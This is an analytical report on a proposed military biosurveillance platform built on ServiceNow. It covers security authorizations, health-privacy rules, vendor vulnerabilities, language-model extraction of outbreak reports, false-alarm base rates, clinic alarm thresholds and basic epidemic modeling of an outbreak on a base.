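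A Secret version is also possible. IronArch Technology's *Scaling COTS Without Breaking It* (2025), a contractor's account of the Army's ServiceNow system, describes a cloud version on the unclassified network and a copy the Army hosts itself on the Secret network. DISA's guide does not cover anything above Secret, so it is unclear how ServiceNow would fit the preference for Top Secret software experience that Petersen reported from DIU's original call.

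These approvals save work, but they don't cover Cyberhill's software. DISA grants a "provisional authorization" to a particular cloud service, not to the company that sells it. The official responsible for a military application then uses that authorization to help judge the application's overall risk. ServiceNow (2022) counted 430 security controls in its IL5 authorization, and Cyberhill would not have to recreate all of those. The official would still have to examine Cyberhill's code, its connectors and any outside AI model.

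ServiceNow's products also differ in their approvals. Walters scheduled AI agents and Workflow Data Fabric for the IL5 cloud from June 2025, and by early 2026 ServiceNow was offering its AI specialists there. But Moveworks, an AI assistant ServiceNow had recently bought, had only FedRAMP Moderate authorization, and ServiceNow (2026) still planned to seek High and IL5 approvals. So Cyberhill can't assume that every new ServiceNow AI feature will be available to military users.

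### Rules on health data and research

Foreign news stories raise few medical privacy questions. Records from military clinics raise many, though Cyberhill hasn't said whether the platform will hold any.

Military hospitals and clinics must follow the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The rule lets them share patient information with a public health authority, without the patient's permission, to prevent or control disease. It also lets them give commanders information that the mission requires about service members, but not about their families. In both cases, staff should normally share only the minimum necessary. For example, a commander may need to know that 12 soldiers have fevers, but not who they are or what else is in their medical files.

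HIPAA's checklist for anonymous data requires staff to remove exact dates and most locations smaller than a state, as well as names, but those dates and locations are the facts that reveal an outbreak. HIPAA also allows a limited data set, which would suit outbreak detection well because it keeps dates, towns and ZIP codes while leaving out names and other direct identifiers. The recipient must sign an agreement on how to use it.

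Research falls under a separate rule, 32 CFR 219, which is the Pentagon's version of the federal policy on human subjects. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. The rule covers studies that use identifiable private information about living people, as well as experiments on them. Unless an exemption applies, an ethics board must review the study, and participants must give informed consent or the board must waive it.

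The regulation excludes public health surveillance that a public health authority conducts or authorizes, if the work is limited to what the authority needs to identify, monitor, assess or investigate a health problem. It also excludes operational activities that an agency authorizes in support of defense or intelligence missions. The research rules would therefore usually not cover analysts who use the platform to look for outbreaks.

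It is less clear whether developing the software counts as research. Testing Cyberhill's disease classifier on clinic records would probably not be research if the company only wanted to see whether the product worked, but it might be if the company were studying how well such classifiers work in general. In 2025 Cyberhill said it would evaluate the prototype in simulated threat environments. If the simulations used fictional patients, they would avoid most of these problems, although analysts who took part in a formal study could be research subjects.

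The Privacy Act could also help outsiders. If officials look up records by a person's name or ID number, the Pentagon must publish a notice describing the system and the kinds of records in it. But a notice for an older system might already cover the platform's data.

### Security flaws in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, the security firm AppOmni discovered a serious flaw in ServiceNow's AI agents and in the software interface to its chatbot. CyberScoop gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10. The flaw let someone without an account impersonate a real user and take actions in that person's name. On October 30, ServiceNow fixed most of the copies it hosts. It also sent patches to customers who host their own, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. It disclosed the problem on January 12, 2026. The next day, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow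 security advisory (AV26-022)* (2026) listed the affected versions and urged administrators to update.

Most of the later reports concern the underlying platform, which Cyberhill's software would also depend on. UpGuard (2026), a security company, described a critical flaw that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in, but it reported no known data breach. *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that attackers apparently used a bug to reach customers' data in June. It is unclear whether that incident affected the government clouds. In July, *ServiceNow уверяет* (Antipov, 2026) reported that hackers had begun exploiting another critical flaw. ServiceNow said that its own systems had not been breached, but customers who hosted the software themselves remained a concern.

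ServiceNow disclosed four more flaws on August 27. Three had the maximum severity score of 10, according to SecurityWeek's *ServiceNow Patches 3 Critical Code Injection Vulnerabilities*. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18885* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute about one of these three, includes ServiceNow's statement that it had updated the copies it hosts and knew of no attacks. Five more flaws followed on September 24, two of them critical. Security NEXT's *「ServiceNow AI Platform」にSQLiなど複数脆弱性* (2026) reports that fixes were available.

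This many flaws in a year is worrying, but it doesn't show that custom software would be safer. ServiceNow has many customers and pays outsiders to find bugs, whereas a small custom system might have just as many bugs that nobody has looked for.

In biosurveillance, an intruder who can change data may be more dangerous than one who can only read it, because much of the source material is public. The intruder could delay a warning by lowering a case count or closing a report. If they were impersonating an analyst, the audit log would probably show the analyst's name.

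ServiceNow patches the copies it hosts, but customers who host their own must apply the patches themselves, according to Techzine's *ServiceNow patches four vulnerabilities in the Now Platform and AI Platform*. A self-hosted copy on the Secret network would be much harder for an outsider to reach, but it could stay vulnerable for longer.

### Commercial platform or custom software

Starting with a commercial product is sensible for a prototype of 12 to 24 months. ServiceNow already has permissions, logs, forms and notifications. With custom software, Cyberhill would have to build and secure these itself, and the Pentagon would have to pay someone to maintain them for years. Custom software could fit the analysts' work more closely, though, because it could be built around outbreaks instead of tickets.

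Cyberhill could lose much of this advantage by changing ServiceNow too heavily. IronArch Technology, which helped the Army combine more than 50 older systems into one ServiceNow system for over a million users, warns that heavy customization can make upgrades painful or even impossible. It recommends building new functions as separate applications rather than changing the core. IronArch sells this kind of work, but it has little reason to exaggerate the product's problems. Its advice is especially relevant to Cyberhill because disease surveillance is much further from ServiceNow's usual business than an Army help desk is.

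Dependence on one supplier is the larger long-term risk. *ACC-RI IT team establishes Army Enterprise Agreement for ServiceNow* (Urbaniak, 2023) describes how the Army negotiated a sole-source agreement for up to $432 million over five years. The Army had planned to sign in July 2023, but officials rushed to finish in December 2022 because the contractor warned that prices would rise on January 1. The Army says it got a very good price, since the same 1.2 million licenses would have cost about $3.9 billion under its previous arrangement.

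Those figures work out to about $72 per license per year under the agreement and $650 without it. They are for IT management products, so they give only a rough idea of what the biosurveillance platform might cost. At $650 each, licenses for 500 analysts would cost $325,000 a year, which is small for a military software project. Licenses for 50,000 commanders and staff would cost $32.5 million a year. The cost therefore depends heavily on whether commanders and staff log in to the platform or just receive its reports by email.

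Federal discounts may not help much, because they apply to upgrades of ServiceNow's IT service products and it isn't clear that a biosurveillance application would qualify. GSA, the agency that negotiates government-wide purchases, announced discounts of up to 70% through September 2028, with options for the IL4 and IL5 clouds (GSA, 2025).

If the Pentagon wanted to leave ServiceNow, it could export the records fairly easily, but it would have to rebuild the screens, workflow rules and access rules. Cyberhill could make the move easier by keeping the outbreak models, the knowledge graph and the archive of source documents outside ServiceNow, in formats that other software can read. That would also bring the platform closer to the open architecture that DIU asked for.

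## Finding a possible outbreak in foreign reports and clinic data

Cyberhill Partners has not explained how the platform will translate, enrich or classify foreign reports. Other organizations already run systems that do this work, and researchers tested several of the methods in 2025 and 2026. The best known is Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which WHO developed with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. More than 110 countries use it, according to *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*, a WHO announcement republished by EMPHNET. These systems suggest which parts of Cyberhill's task are easy and which are hard.

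### Collecting reports and removing copies

EIOS collects items from around 15,000 public sources, including news sites, social media and scientific papers, according to *Epidemic intelligence data of Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, European Region, 2012 to 2022*. Nobody reads every item, so each team sets up a "board", a saved set of filters that shows only the items it wants. *The World Health Organization’s public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes filters for the type of threat, time, country, source and language.

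The choice of sources greatly affects the workload. Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, compared two boards at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health agency, over two weeks in July 2023. The team's usual board had 56 sources and produced 1,138 articles, while a much broader board had over 1,000 sources and produced 35,546. The team reported 20 threats during those two weeks. On the day of screening, the small board contained 15 of them and the large one 16, so finding one more threat would have meant screening 34,408 more articles. The other four came from restricted official channels, such as the European Union's early warning system, and could not have been found by screening news. The comparison includes only threats that the team reported, so the true share that each board caught may be lower.

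A source can also stop working without anyone noticing. When the German team checked its 56 sources that December, only 35 were active. EIOS had marked five of the others as inactive, but it hadn't marked the remaining 16, which had supplied nothing for months. An analyst who sees no reports from a region may not know whether the region is healthy or the source has failed, so Cyberhill's platform should warn its users when a source stops supplying reports.

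The next job is to remove copies. News agencies sell one story to many newspapers, so a single cluster of fevers can look like ten. The simplest method is to delete items with the same web address. Paudyal, Deschinkel and colleagues did this in *Media-Derived Epidemic Intelligence for Avian Influenza* when they merged two collections of European news about bird flu. Matching addresses works when the software has collected one page twice, but not when ten newspapers print the same agency story on their own sites. Comparing the wording catches most of those copies, but not those that somebody has rewritten or translated.

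After that, the software has to compare the events. The method in *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) first filters articles by keywords in their original language (English, Spanish or French). A language model then answers a question in English about whether the text discusses a recent event of a certain type in a certain place. *EpiGator* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts the details of each event, puts them into a standard form and then groups the articles that match.

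Merging reports of separate outbreaks is more dangerous than leaving duplicates ungrouped. An analyst wastes a few minutes on ten copies of the same article, but if the software merges two cholera outbreaks in neighboring districts, the analyst sees only one. It is therefore safer to keep every article and show the group as one item that the analyst can open and split.

### Translation

Disease names cause some of the worst translation errors. In Spanish, the medical term for anthrax is *carbunco*, while *ántrax* can mean an ordinary cluster of boils. French doctors call anthrax *charbon*, which is also the word for coal. Software that mistranslates these words could report anthrax, a biological weapons agent, when a patient has boils, or miss a case of anthrax because it translated *charbon* as coal. Number formats can also cause errors. In German, "1.200" means twelve hundred, but an English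 reader would take it for slightly more than one.

A developer has three main options:

- Search the original text with a list of disease names in each language. This is cheap and predictable, but it misses slang, misspellings and diseases that nobody put on the list.
- Translate everything into English and do all the later steps there. This needs only one set of rules and models, but an error in the translation affects everything after it.
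- Have a language model read the original and fill in the record in English. This avoids the intermediate translation, but an analyst who can't read the original will find it harder to check.

The third option, which gives the analyst a full translation beside the original text, seems best for rare languages and unfamiliar diseases. Paudyal and colleagues criticize systems that search mainly in English or use basic machine translation, because these systems lose the local vocabulary used in early reports. A keyword list is still useful as a backup for catching errors, such as when the French text contains *charbon* but the English record mentions neither anthrax nor coal.

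Language can also distort the tests. When Paudyal and colleagues first graded their model, it seemed to find only 40% of the animal species in the articles. Their answer key lacked some French and German words, such as *volailles* (poultry) and *canards* (ducks), so the grading rejected correct answers. Adding the words raised the figure to 58%. An evaluation of Cyberhill's translation would need graders who know the languages, including local names for diseases.

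### Extracting the disease, place, date and case count

Older systems extract facts with handwritten rules, for example by looking for a number near the word "cases". *Exploring the Performance of Large Language Models for Event Detection and Extraction* (Tanev, Stefanovitch and colleagues, 2025) compared two such systems with newer language models, using the titles and opening sentences of 854 health news items from 2024, which people had annotated.

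They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of extracted values that are right, and recall is the share of the values in the text that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a scale where 1 is perfect, the rule-based systems scored 0.61 for the number of human cases and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 0.84. Their scores for deaths were closer, at 0.92 and 0.97.

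Consoli, Coletti and colleagues (2025), in *An Epidemiological Knowledge Graph*, tested models on 171 reports from a database that experts had annotated and, where necessary, translated. GPT-4 scored 0.84 for the name of the disease. Paudyal and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model small enough to run on their own computers, on 400 bird flu articles in several European languages, all labeled by one person. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) uses OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on scientific papers about outbreaks of Lassa fever and Zika.

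| Test | Model | Country | Exact place | Date | Case count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consoli and colleagues, outbreak reports | GPT-4 | 0.95 | Not tested | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Tanev and colleagues, openings of news items | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.94 | 0.70 | Not scored | 0.84 |
| Paudyal and colleagues, bird flu news | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.88 | Not tested |
| *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis*, Lassa papers | gpt-oss-120b | 1.00 | 0.53 | High, by category | 0.79, with deaths |
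| *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis*, Zika papers | gpt-oss-120b | 1.00 | 0.50 | High, by category | 0.93, with deaths |

The scores come from different texts and grading rules, so they can't be used to rank the models. But the models consistently found the country more easily than the exact place. This matters for the military because a warning to a camp has to name the town, although a weekly summary for Africa Command may need only the country. Some of the errors may again come from the grading, since a town's name can have several spellings. Tanev and colleagues looked up alternative names in a map database to reduce this problem, and another model in their test scored 0.84 for places.

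EIOS identifies place names in the text, works out which place is meant when several share a name, and links it to GeoNames, a public database of places. Cyberhill could do the same and show the analyst the other possible places. A simple rule can fix some errors. The models in Tanev's test often gave the Democratic Republic of the Congo the country code "DCG" instead of "CD", and the researchers wrote a short procedure to correct it.

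Case counts are difficult to record because one article may give several. A story might mention 11 new cases, 240 since January, 60 confirmed by a laboratory and 9 deaths. If a newspaper publishes running totals of 11 cases on Monday, 15 on Tuesday and 19 on Wednesday, software that adds them up will count 45 patients when there are 19. The record therefore needs to show whether a count is new or cumulative and whether the cases are suspected or confirmed.

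Consoli and colleagues reduced such errors by running three models and taking the majority answer. If the models output 15, 17 and 15, the system records 15. This helps with random errors, but not when a confusing sentence causes all three models to make the same mistake. A disagreement between models might be more useful to the analyst than the majority answer, since it shows which numbers to check.

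A model can mistake an old outbreak for a new one if it gets the date wrong. Newspapers run anniversary stories, court reports about past food poisonings and scientific findings about last year's epidemic. Even a report of a new outbreak has at least two dates. In a WHO notice about Nipah virus in India that Consoli and colleagues use as an example, the outbreak date was May 19, 2018, but the notice was dated May 31. Using the publication date would place the outbreak 12 days too late. A model also has to use the article's date to interpret phrases like "last Tuesday", and it should leave the date field blank if the article gives no date.

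Counting the separate outbreaks in a text can also be hard. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews*, the model scored 0.91 at counting outbreaks in papers on Lassa fever but only 0.47 in papers on Zika. Poor counting defeats the purpose of removing duplicates, because one outbreak may still appear as three records, or three outbreaks may be merged into a single record.

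Newer models would probably do better, since most of the tested models date from 2023 and 2024 and all are well behind the best models of late 2026. But Cyberhill can use only models that the Pentagon approves for the platform's network, and even a better model can't identify a town that the journalist didn't name.

### Classifying the reports and putting them in order

The first step in classification is to decide whether a report is relevant. Much of the news about bird flu covers egg prices, recipes and the stock market. In Paudyal's study, the language model discarded about 54% of the Google News articles the search found.

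EIOS sorts items into more than 600 categories, such as diseases, symptoms and public health measures. When the German team tested it in 2023, it assigned these categories by matching keywords. Keyword matching is fast, and an analyst can see why an item got its label. But an article containing the sentence "doctors have ruled out cholera" will still get the label "cholera".

A classifier trained on examples that people have labeled can be surprisingly good at a narrow task. In *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), every trained classifier outperformed the generative language models at deciding whether a news article was relevant to the mpox epidemic. Even naive Bayes, a decades-old method that adds up the evidence from individual words, did better than the language models. This is probably because relevant articles use distinctive words. But a new disease has no labeled examples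 to train a classifier on, while a language model can start work as soon as someone describes what to look for.

It therefore makes sense to use keywords and trained classifiers for the large volume of news about familiar diseases, and a language model for unclear cases and new threats. This would also be cheaper. Tanev and colleagues found that the language models were the slowest and most expensive method in their test, and that the rule-based system was the fastest.

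The best language model in Tanev's test scored 0.61 at assigning broad categories to the news items but 0.31 at assigning detailed ones. The researchers compared the model's answers with another classifier's output, not with human labels, so some of the disagreements may be the other classifier's mistakes.

Paudyal and colleagues print a sample record in which the model gave a French article a plausible but wrong label. The article was about bird flu raising the price of animal feed for an animal welfare group in the town of Grimaud. The model labeled it a "wild warning", the category for deaths of wild birds, and dated the event January 1, 2023. Someone who saw only the map would think that wild birds had died in Grimaud.

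A classifier that has to choose from a list of diseases may label an unexplained fever as malaria because malaria is the most common cause in the region. The classifier must therefore be able to answer "unknown", and a serious unknown illness should rank high. If Cyberhill's classifier only labels articles with the diseases they mention, it will be least useful for outbreaks of unidentified illnesses, which are the most important to catch.

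The last step is to rank the items. A simple score could add points for deaths, sick health workers, an unusual disease, or a US base nearby, and subtract points for old news. An analyst could see how each item got its score. A language model can account for subtler features but may score the same item differently after an update. Neither method should rank items by the number of articles, because that would favor countries with many newspapers and put new outbreaks too low, since they often have only one report at first.

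BEACON, a public system described in Boston University's *BU Launches an Open-Source Infectious Diseases Monitoring Tool*, uses a language model to translate and prioritize incoming items and draft a report. An expert then decides whether to publish the report. WHO and its partners launched a new version of EIOS on October 13, 2025, which adds AI and a multilingual interface, according to the EIOS Newsletter.

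### Why most flagged reports are false alarms

Suppose that the platform collects 10,000 reports a day and that 20 of them describe real threats. Assume also that its sensitivity, the share of real threats it flags, is 95%, and that its specificity, the share of harmless reports it leaves unflagged, is 99%.

It will flag 19 of the 20 real threats. It will also wrongly flag 1% of the 9,980 harmless reports, or about 100. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged reports that are real threats, is therefore only 19 out of about 119, or 16%.

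| Specificity | Real threats flagged | Harmless items flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 19 | About 100 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 19 | About 10 | 66% |

At two minutes an item, the longer list takes about four hours to read and the shorter one about an hour. Raising the sensitivity from 95% to 100% would add only one real item to the list, without removing any of the 100 false ones. But that item could be the most important of the day, so reducing false alarms doesn't make missed threats acceptable.

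The low share of real threats, known as the base rate, causes this problem, so a test on a carefully chosen collection can be misleading. In the mpox study, 64% of the articles were relevant. A classifier with the same 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a positive predictive value of over 99% on that collection, but only 16% on the hypothetical Pentagon stream. If Cyberhill reports an accuracy figure, the first question is what share of the test items were real threats.

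The example assumes a base rate of 20 in 10,000, or 2 per 1,000. Real systems have had both higher and lower rates. The small German board yielded about 13 threats per 1,000 articles and the large one 0.5. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers five months of EIOS use at South Korea's national disease control agency in 2023. Staff found that 2,844 of 99,945 items met their criteria, and 425 of those proved to be possible threats to the country, or about 4 per 1,000 items. These figures count threats rather than articles about threats, so they are only roughly comparable with the example.

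Checking confirmed only 15% of the items that the Korean staff picked, almost the same as the 16% in the example. Eight trained people handled about 650 items a day. At that pace, 10,000 items a day would need more than 120 people, which is the practical reason to filter automatically.

Existing systems may perform much worse than the example. *Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention*, which pools earlier studies, reports an average sensitivity of 64% and specificity of 97%. At those rates, the platform would catch 13 of the 20 real threats and flag about 300 harmless items, for a positive predictive value of 4%. Because the studies differed enormously, this result is a reason for caution but does not predict how the platform would perform.

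The language models in Tanev's test had a similar weakness. Most of them found every article that reported a health event, but only about 40% of the articles they flagged reported one, even after another program had removed most of the irrelevant news. A model that flagged everything would also find every relevant article, so finding them all is not impressive by itself. The researchers suspect that the false alarms were partly due to their instructions, which asked for significant events in general and not just those related to health.

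A second check is the most promising way to reduce false alarms. Suppose that a slower, more thorough model checks the 119 flagged items, removes 90% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the real ones. The analyst then gets 18 real items and 10 false ones, a positive predictive value of 64%. But the second model has to make different mistakes from the first. If both always treat *ántrax* as meaning anthrax, the second check won't remove the false alarms caused by that error.

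Repeated coverage helps in a similar way, since ten articles about an outbreak give the software ten chances to notice it. But that much coverage usually comes later, so the software has to recognize the first article to give an early warning.

### Alarms on clinic counts

Clinic data starts as text too. A nurse writes down why the patient came, and software assigns the visit to a group such as "fever" or "stomach illness". *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing*, a review, notes that most clinical information in electronic records is free text. *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms* points out that keyword rules have trouble with slang and negatives, so they may count "no fever" as a fever. It also says that trained models handle varied wording better but need many records labeled by experts. A language model could reduce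 that labeling, although medical privacy rules would limit where it could run.

Once the software has counted the visits, it compares each count with what is normal. Suppose that 400 clinics each see an average of four fever cases a day. The number varies by chance. If patients fall ill independently and the average stays constant, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, and the probability that a clinic sees exactly *k* cases is:

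P(k) = e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / k!

The chance of 10 or more cases in a clinic on a normal day is about 0.8%, so with 400 clinics it happens about three times a day. The chance of 13 or more is about 0.03%, which gives one false alarm every nine days.

The higher threshold is much easier on analysts, but it misses smaller outbreaks. The table shows what happens if an outbreak adds an average of 6 or 12 cases a day at one clinic.

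| Alarm at | False alarms across 400 clinics | Daily chance of an alarm with 6 extra cases | Daily chance of an alarm with 12 extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | About 3 a day | 54% | 96% |
| 13 or more | About 1 every 9 days | 21% | 81% |

If the smaller outbreak lasts three days, the lower threshold has a 90% chance of catching it at least once, compared with about 50% for the higher threshold.

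Grouping clinics can improve both numbers. If an outbreak adds only two cases a day at each of ten neighboring clinics, an alarm set at 13 cases has an 8% chance of going off at one or more of them on a given day. The ten clinics' combined count is normally 40 and averages 60 during the outbreak. An alarm set at a total of 60 would catch the outbreak 52% of the time, and with 40 such groups there would be a false alarm only about every 13 days. But a small outbreak at one clinic can go unnoticed in the total. Adding up several days' counts has a similar effect for outbreaks that grow slowly, but the alarm comes later.

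Fever counts at real clinics vary more than the Poisson model predicts. More people come on Mondays than on Sundays, and more have fevers in winter. If the average rises from four to six in winter and nobody changes the threshold of 10, false alarms increase from three a day to about 34. Counts also change when military populations move. If 500 troops arrive for an exercise, the local clinic will see more fevers even if everyone is as healthy as before. The software therefore needs data on how many people each clinic serves so that it can adjust the expected count.

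ESSENCE, the military's existing system for clinic visits, belongs to a family of software that already offers statistical alarms across time and place. Cyberhill would gain little by rebuilding these alarms and more by combining them with foreign reports. With a threshold of 10, an average of three clinics worldwide will raise a false alarm each day. But if a newspaper reports an unexplained fever in one town, the chance that the clinic at the nearby base will raise a false alarm that day is under 1%, so an alarm there deserves attention even though the same alarm elsewhere might not. This is a stronger reason for a shared platform than saving analysts from opening several programs, but it depends on Cyberhill getting access to clinic data, and the company hasn't announced that it has this access.

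### Confirming a signal

Analysts call an unverified sign of a possible threat a signal. At the Robert Koch Institute, the officer on duty selects signals with five criteria. Four come from the International Health Regulations, the treaty on reporting health emergencies:

- a serious effect on public health
- an unusual or unexpected event
- a risk of international spread
- a risk of restrictions on travel or trade

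The institute also considers strong media interest in Germany. The officer then checks the signal against official sources, assesses how much it matters to Germany, and presents it at a daily meeting, where colleagues decide whether to report it. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues found that this process took a median of two days, or one working day, from the signal's appearance to the report.

The Korean agency also compares several sources. If public statements aren't enough, its staff can send official letters through embassies or contact the office that each country designates under the International Health Regulations. Kim and colleagues found five events on WHO's list that the staff had not treated as threats to South Korea, so even experienced teams disagree about which events are threats.

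Ten newspapers that quote the same hospital director count as one source, so independent confirmation is harder to get than it seems. A laboratory result is usually much better evidence, though the laboratory may have received a poor sample or tested for the wrong disease. A negative malaria test makes malaria less likely but doesn't rule it out. The most useful step for US forces may be to call a partner laboratory or the medical staff at the nearest base, who can ask local doctors whether they have seen anything unusual.

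A government may deny an outbreak because it has investigated and found nothing, or because it fears losing tourists. The platform should therefore record who denied the outbreak, when, and what tests they had done, instead of simply changing the record to "false".

Cyberhill's choice of ServiceNow looks most sensible for record-keeping. The six German officers gave EIOS a median rating of 4 out of 5 for detecting signals, but only 2 for documenting them and 1.5 for reporting them. They said copying information from EIOS into the daily report took a lot of time. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues recommend connecting EIOS to an event management system, which would track each signal as staff investigate it, much as ServiceNow tracks tickets. The sample is tiny, but the officers' complaint closely matches Cyberhill's argument about disconnected tools.

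### Natural, accidental or deliberate

An alarm should be raised even if the cause of an outbreak is unknown. The cause still matters, because a deliberate attack could happen again and would call for a law enforcement or military response. Cyberhill hasn't claimed that its platform will determine whether an outbreak was deliberate, and public reports and clinic counts would rarely be enough to tell.

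Investigators combine several kinds of evidence because none is usually enough alone. A strange pattern of cases, for example, may only mean that a disease has spread to a new area or that doctors have started testing for it. Investigators ask whether the disease normally occurs in that place and season, and whether the patients share a plausible exposure, such as a meal, a water supply or contact with sick animals. They also map where and when people fell ill. Laboratories compare the microbe's genome with those from patients, animals and collections elsewhere. Police and intelligence agencies look for people who had the means and intention to cause harm.

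The first explanation for an outbreak can be wrong. In 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, Oregon, became ill with salmonella, many after eating at restaurant salad bars. The pattern of illness looked like ordinary food poisoning, and health officials initially suspected that food workers had spread the bacteria by accident. A year later, criminal investigators found a matching strain in the laboratory of a religious commune whose members had contaminated the food.

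In 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed tainted meat. Outside scientists later mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow area downwind of a military laboratory, which had accidentally released the bacteria. Natural outbreaks can also be mistaken for attacks. After the 1999 war in Kosovo, an outbreak of tularemia, a disease that many armies have studied as a weapon, raised fears of an attack. Investigators concluded that it was natural and that rodents had contaminated food and water in damaged homes.

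Base rates also matter when judging whether an outbreak is deliberate. Suppose that one in 1,000 unusual outbreaks is deliberate, and that a certain clue appears in 80% of deliberate outbreaks but only 5% of natural ones. An outbreak with that clue would still have less than a 2% chance of being deliberate. These numbers are invented, and intelligence about a specific enemy could raise the starting probability a great deal. But the example gives a good reason for the platform not to label an outbreak "deliberate" because of one odd feature. It should instead leave the cause as "unknown", list the evidence for each explanation, and alert the people who can investigate.

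## Modelling an outbreak and planning the response

Once analysts have confirmed an outbreak, commanders need to know how many troops could fall ill, how soon, and what would reduce the number. Cyberhill Partners intends the platform to help with this but has not published its modeling method. The company could program standard equations, use other groups' existing forecasts, or have AI write the models. Researchers have tested all three approaches, mostly on flu and COVID-19.

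### The basic epidemic model

William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published the ancestor of most epidemic models in 1927. Its simplest version divides a population of N people into three groups. S people are susceptible, I people are infected and can infect others, and Z people have recovered and are immune. Textbooks usually call the recovered group R, but that letter also stands for the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Three equations give the daily change in each group:

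dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dZ/dt = γI

Beta (β) is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. Only a share S/N of the population can still catch the disease, so the I infected people cause βSI/N new infections a day. The newly infected people move from the susceptible group to the infected group. Gamma (γ) is the share of infected people who recover each day. If people are infectious for five days on average, γ is 1/5, or 0.2.

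At the start, when nearly everyone is susceptible, R = β/γ. Someone who infects 0.4 people a day for five days infects two people in all, so R is 2. Later, each infected person infects only R × S/N others, and the outbreak peaks when that number falls to 1.

The equations assume that everyone mixes equally, that people become infectious as soon as they catch the disease, and that recovery brings lasting immunity. On a real base, soldiers mostly infect the people they live and work with and soon run out of new people to infect, so the simple model usually overestimates the total number of infections.

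### Estimating R from the first cases

Doctors can estimate the infectious period by testing patients repeatedly, or by tracing whom each patient infected and when. R is harder to measure directly because tracing misses many infections, so analysts usually calculate it from how fast cases grow.

Suppose that a base records 20 cases in one week and 80 in the next. Cases have grown fourfold in seven days, so they double every 3.5 days. The daily growth rate is ln(4)/7, or about 0.2. In the simple model:

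R = 1 + growth rate × infectious period = 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2

The estimate of R depends heavily on the assumed infectious period. With the same case counts, R would be 1.6 if people were infectious for three days, 2.6 if they were infectious for eight, and about 2.8 if they were infectious for five days after a two-day delay. A planner given an estimate of R should ask which infectious period the analyst assumed.

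Changes in testing can also distort the estimate of R. If the clinic doubled its testing in the second week, true infections may only have doubled, and R would be about 1.5. Even with perfect testing, counts of 20 and 80 are so small that chance alone leaves a 90% range for R of about 1.7 to 2.3.

### An outbreak on a closed base

Now suppose that ten people are infected on a base of 5,000, that nobody enters or leaves, and that R is 2 with a five-day infectious period. If z is the share of people who eventually catch the disease, the equations lead to:

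z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

There is no simple formula for z, but it is easy to find by trial and error. When R is 2, a guess of 0.8 gives 1 − e^(−1.6), which is also about 0.8, so about 80% of the base is eventually infected. The outbreak peaks when half the base is still susceptible, but about 770 people are infectious at that point, and they keep infecting others as the outbreak declines.

Measures that cut transmission by 30%, such as masks and separate mealtimes, would lower R to 1.4.

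| | No measures (R = 2) | Transmission cut by 30% (R = 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Early doubling time | 3.5 days | 8.7 days |
| Peak | About day 30 | About day 58 |
| Most people infectious at once | 770 | 230 |
| Total infected | 4,000 (80%) | 2,550 (51%) |

The 30% cut reduces the total by over a third and the peak by 70%. The lower peak may matter more to a commander, because the peak determines how many soldiers are absent on the worst day and how many beds the clinic needs.

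Cases double twice in a week, so a commander who acts a week later starts with about 40 infected people instead of ten. The effect of the delay depends on how strong the measures are. If they lower R only to 1.4, the delay adds fewer than 50 infections to the total, because the outbreak continues until too few people are left to infect. But the peak comes about 11 days sooner, leaving less time to bring in medicine or staff. If the measures lower R to 0.8, the outbreak dies out, and its size depends almost entirely on when they began. Starting with ten infected people would lead to about 50 infections in all, and waiting a week would raise that to more than 200.

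The uncertainty in R widens the forecast quickly:

| R | Infectious after 1 week | Infectious after 2 weeks | Most infectious at once | Total infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 26 | 67 | 500 | 3,450 |
| 2.0 | 40 | 148 | 770 | 4,000 |
| 2.3 | 60 | 307 | 1,020 | 4,300 |

The highest number is a little over twice the lowest after one week and almost five times the lowest after two. But the totals differ by only about a quarter. A planner can therefore be fairly sure that an unchecked outbreak would infect most of the base, but can't know how many soldiers will be ill on a given day.

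These equations also leave out luck, which matters when there are very few cases. If one infected soldier arrives and R is 2, the outbreak has about a 50% chance of dying out without any action, because many infected people infect nobody.

### Comparing countermeasures

A planner can compare countermeasures by changing the part of the model that each one affects. Vaccination reduces the number of susceptible people, and isolation shortens the time patients can infect others. For example, a planner could model giving half the base a vaccine that fully protects 60% of recipients, and having medical staff isolate patients after 3.5 days on average instead of five.

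| Plan | Total infected | Most infectious at once |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 4,000 | 770 |
| Isolation after 3.5 days | 2,550 | 230 |
| Vaccination before the outbreak | 1,800 | 170 |
| Both | 200 | 10 |

Isolation and vaccination each lower R to 1.4, but vaccination prevents more infections because it also makes 1,500 people immune. If the troops get the vaccine only when the outbreak begins and it takes two weeks to work, total infections rise to about 2,050. It is therefore best to vaccinate troops before they deploy, when the risk may still seem remote.

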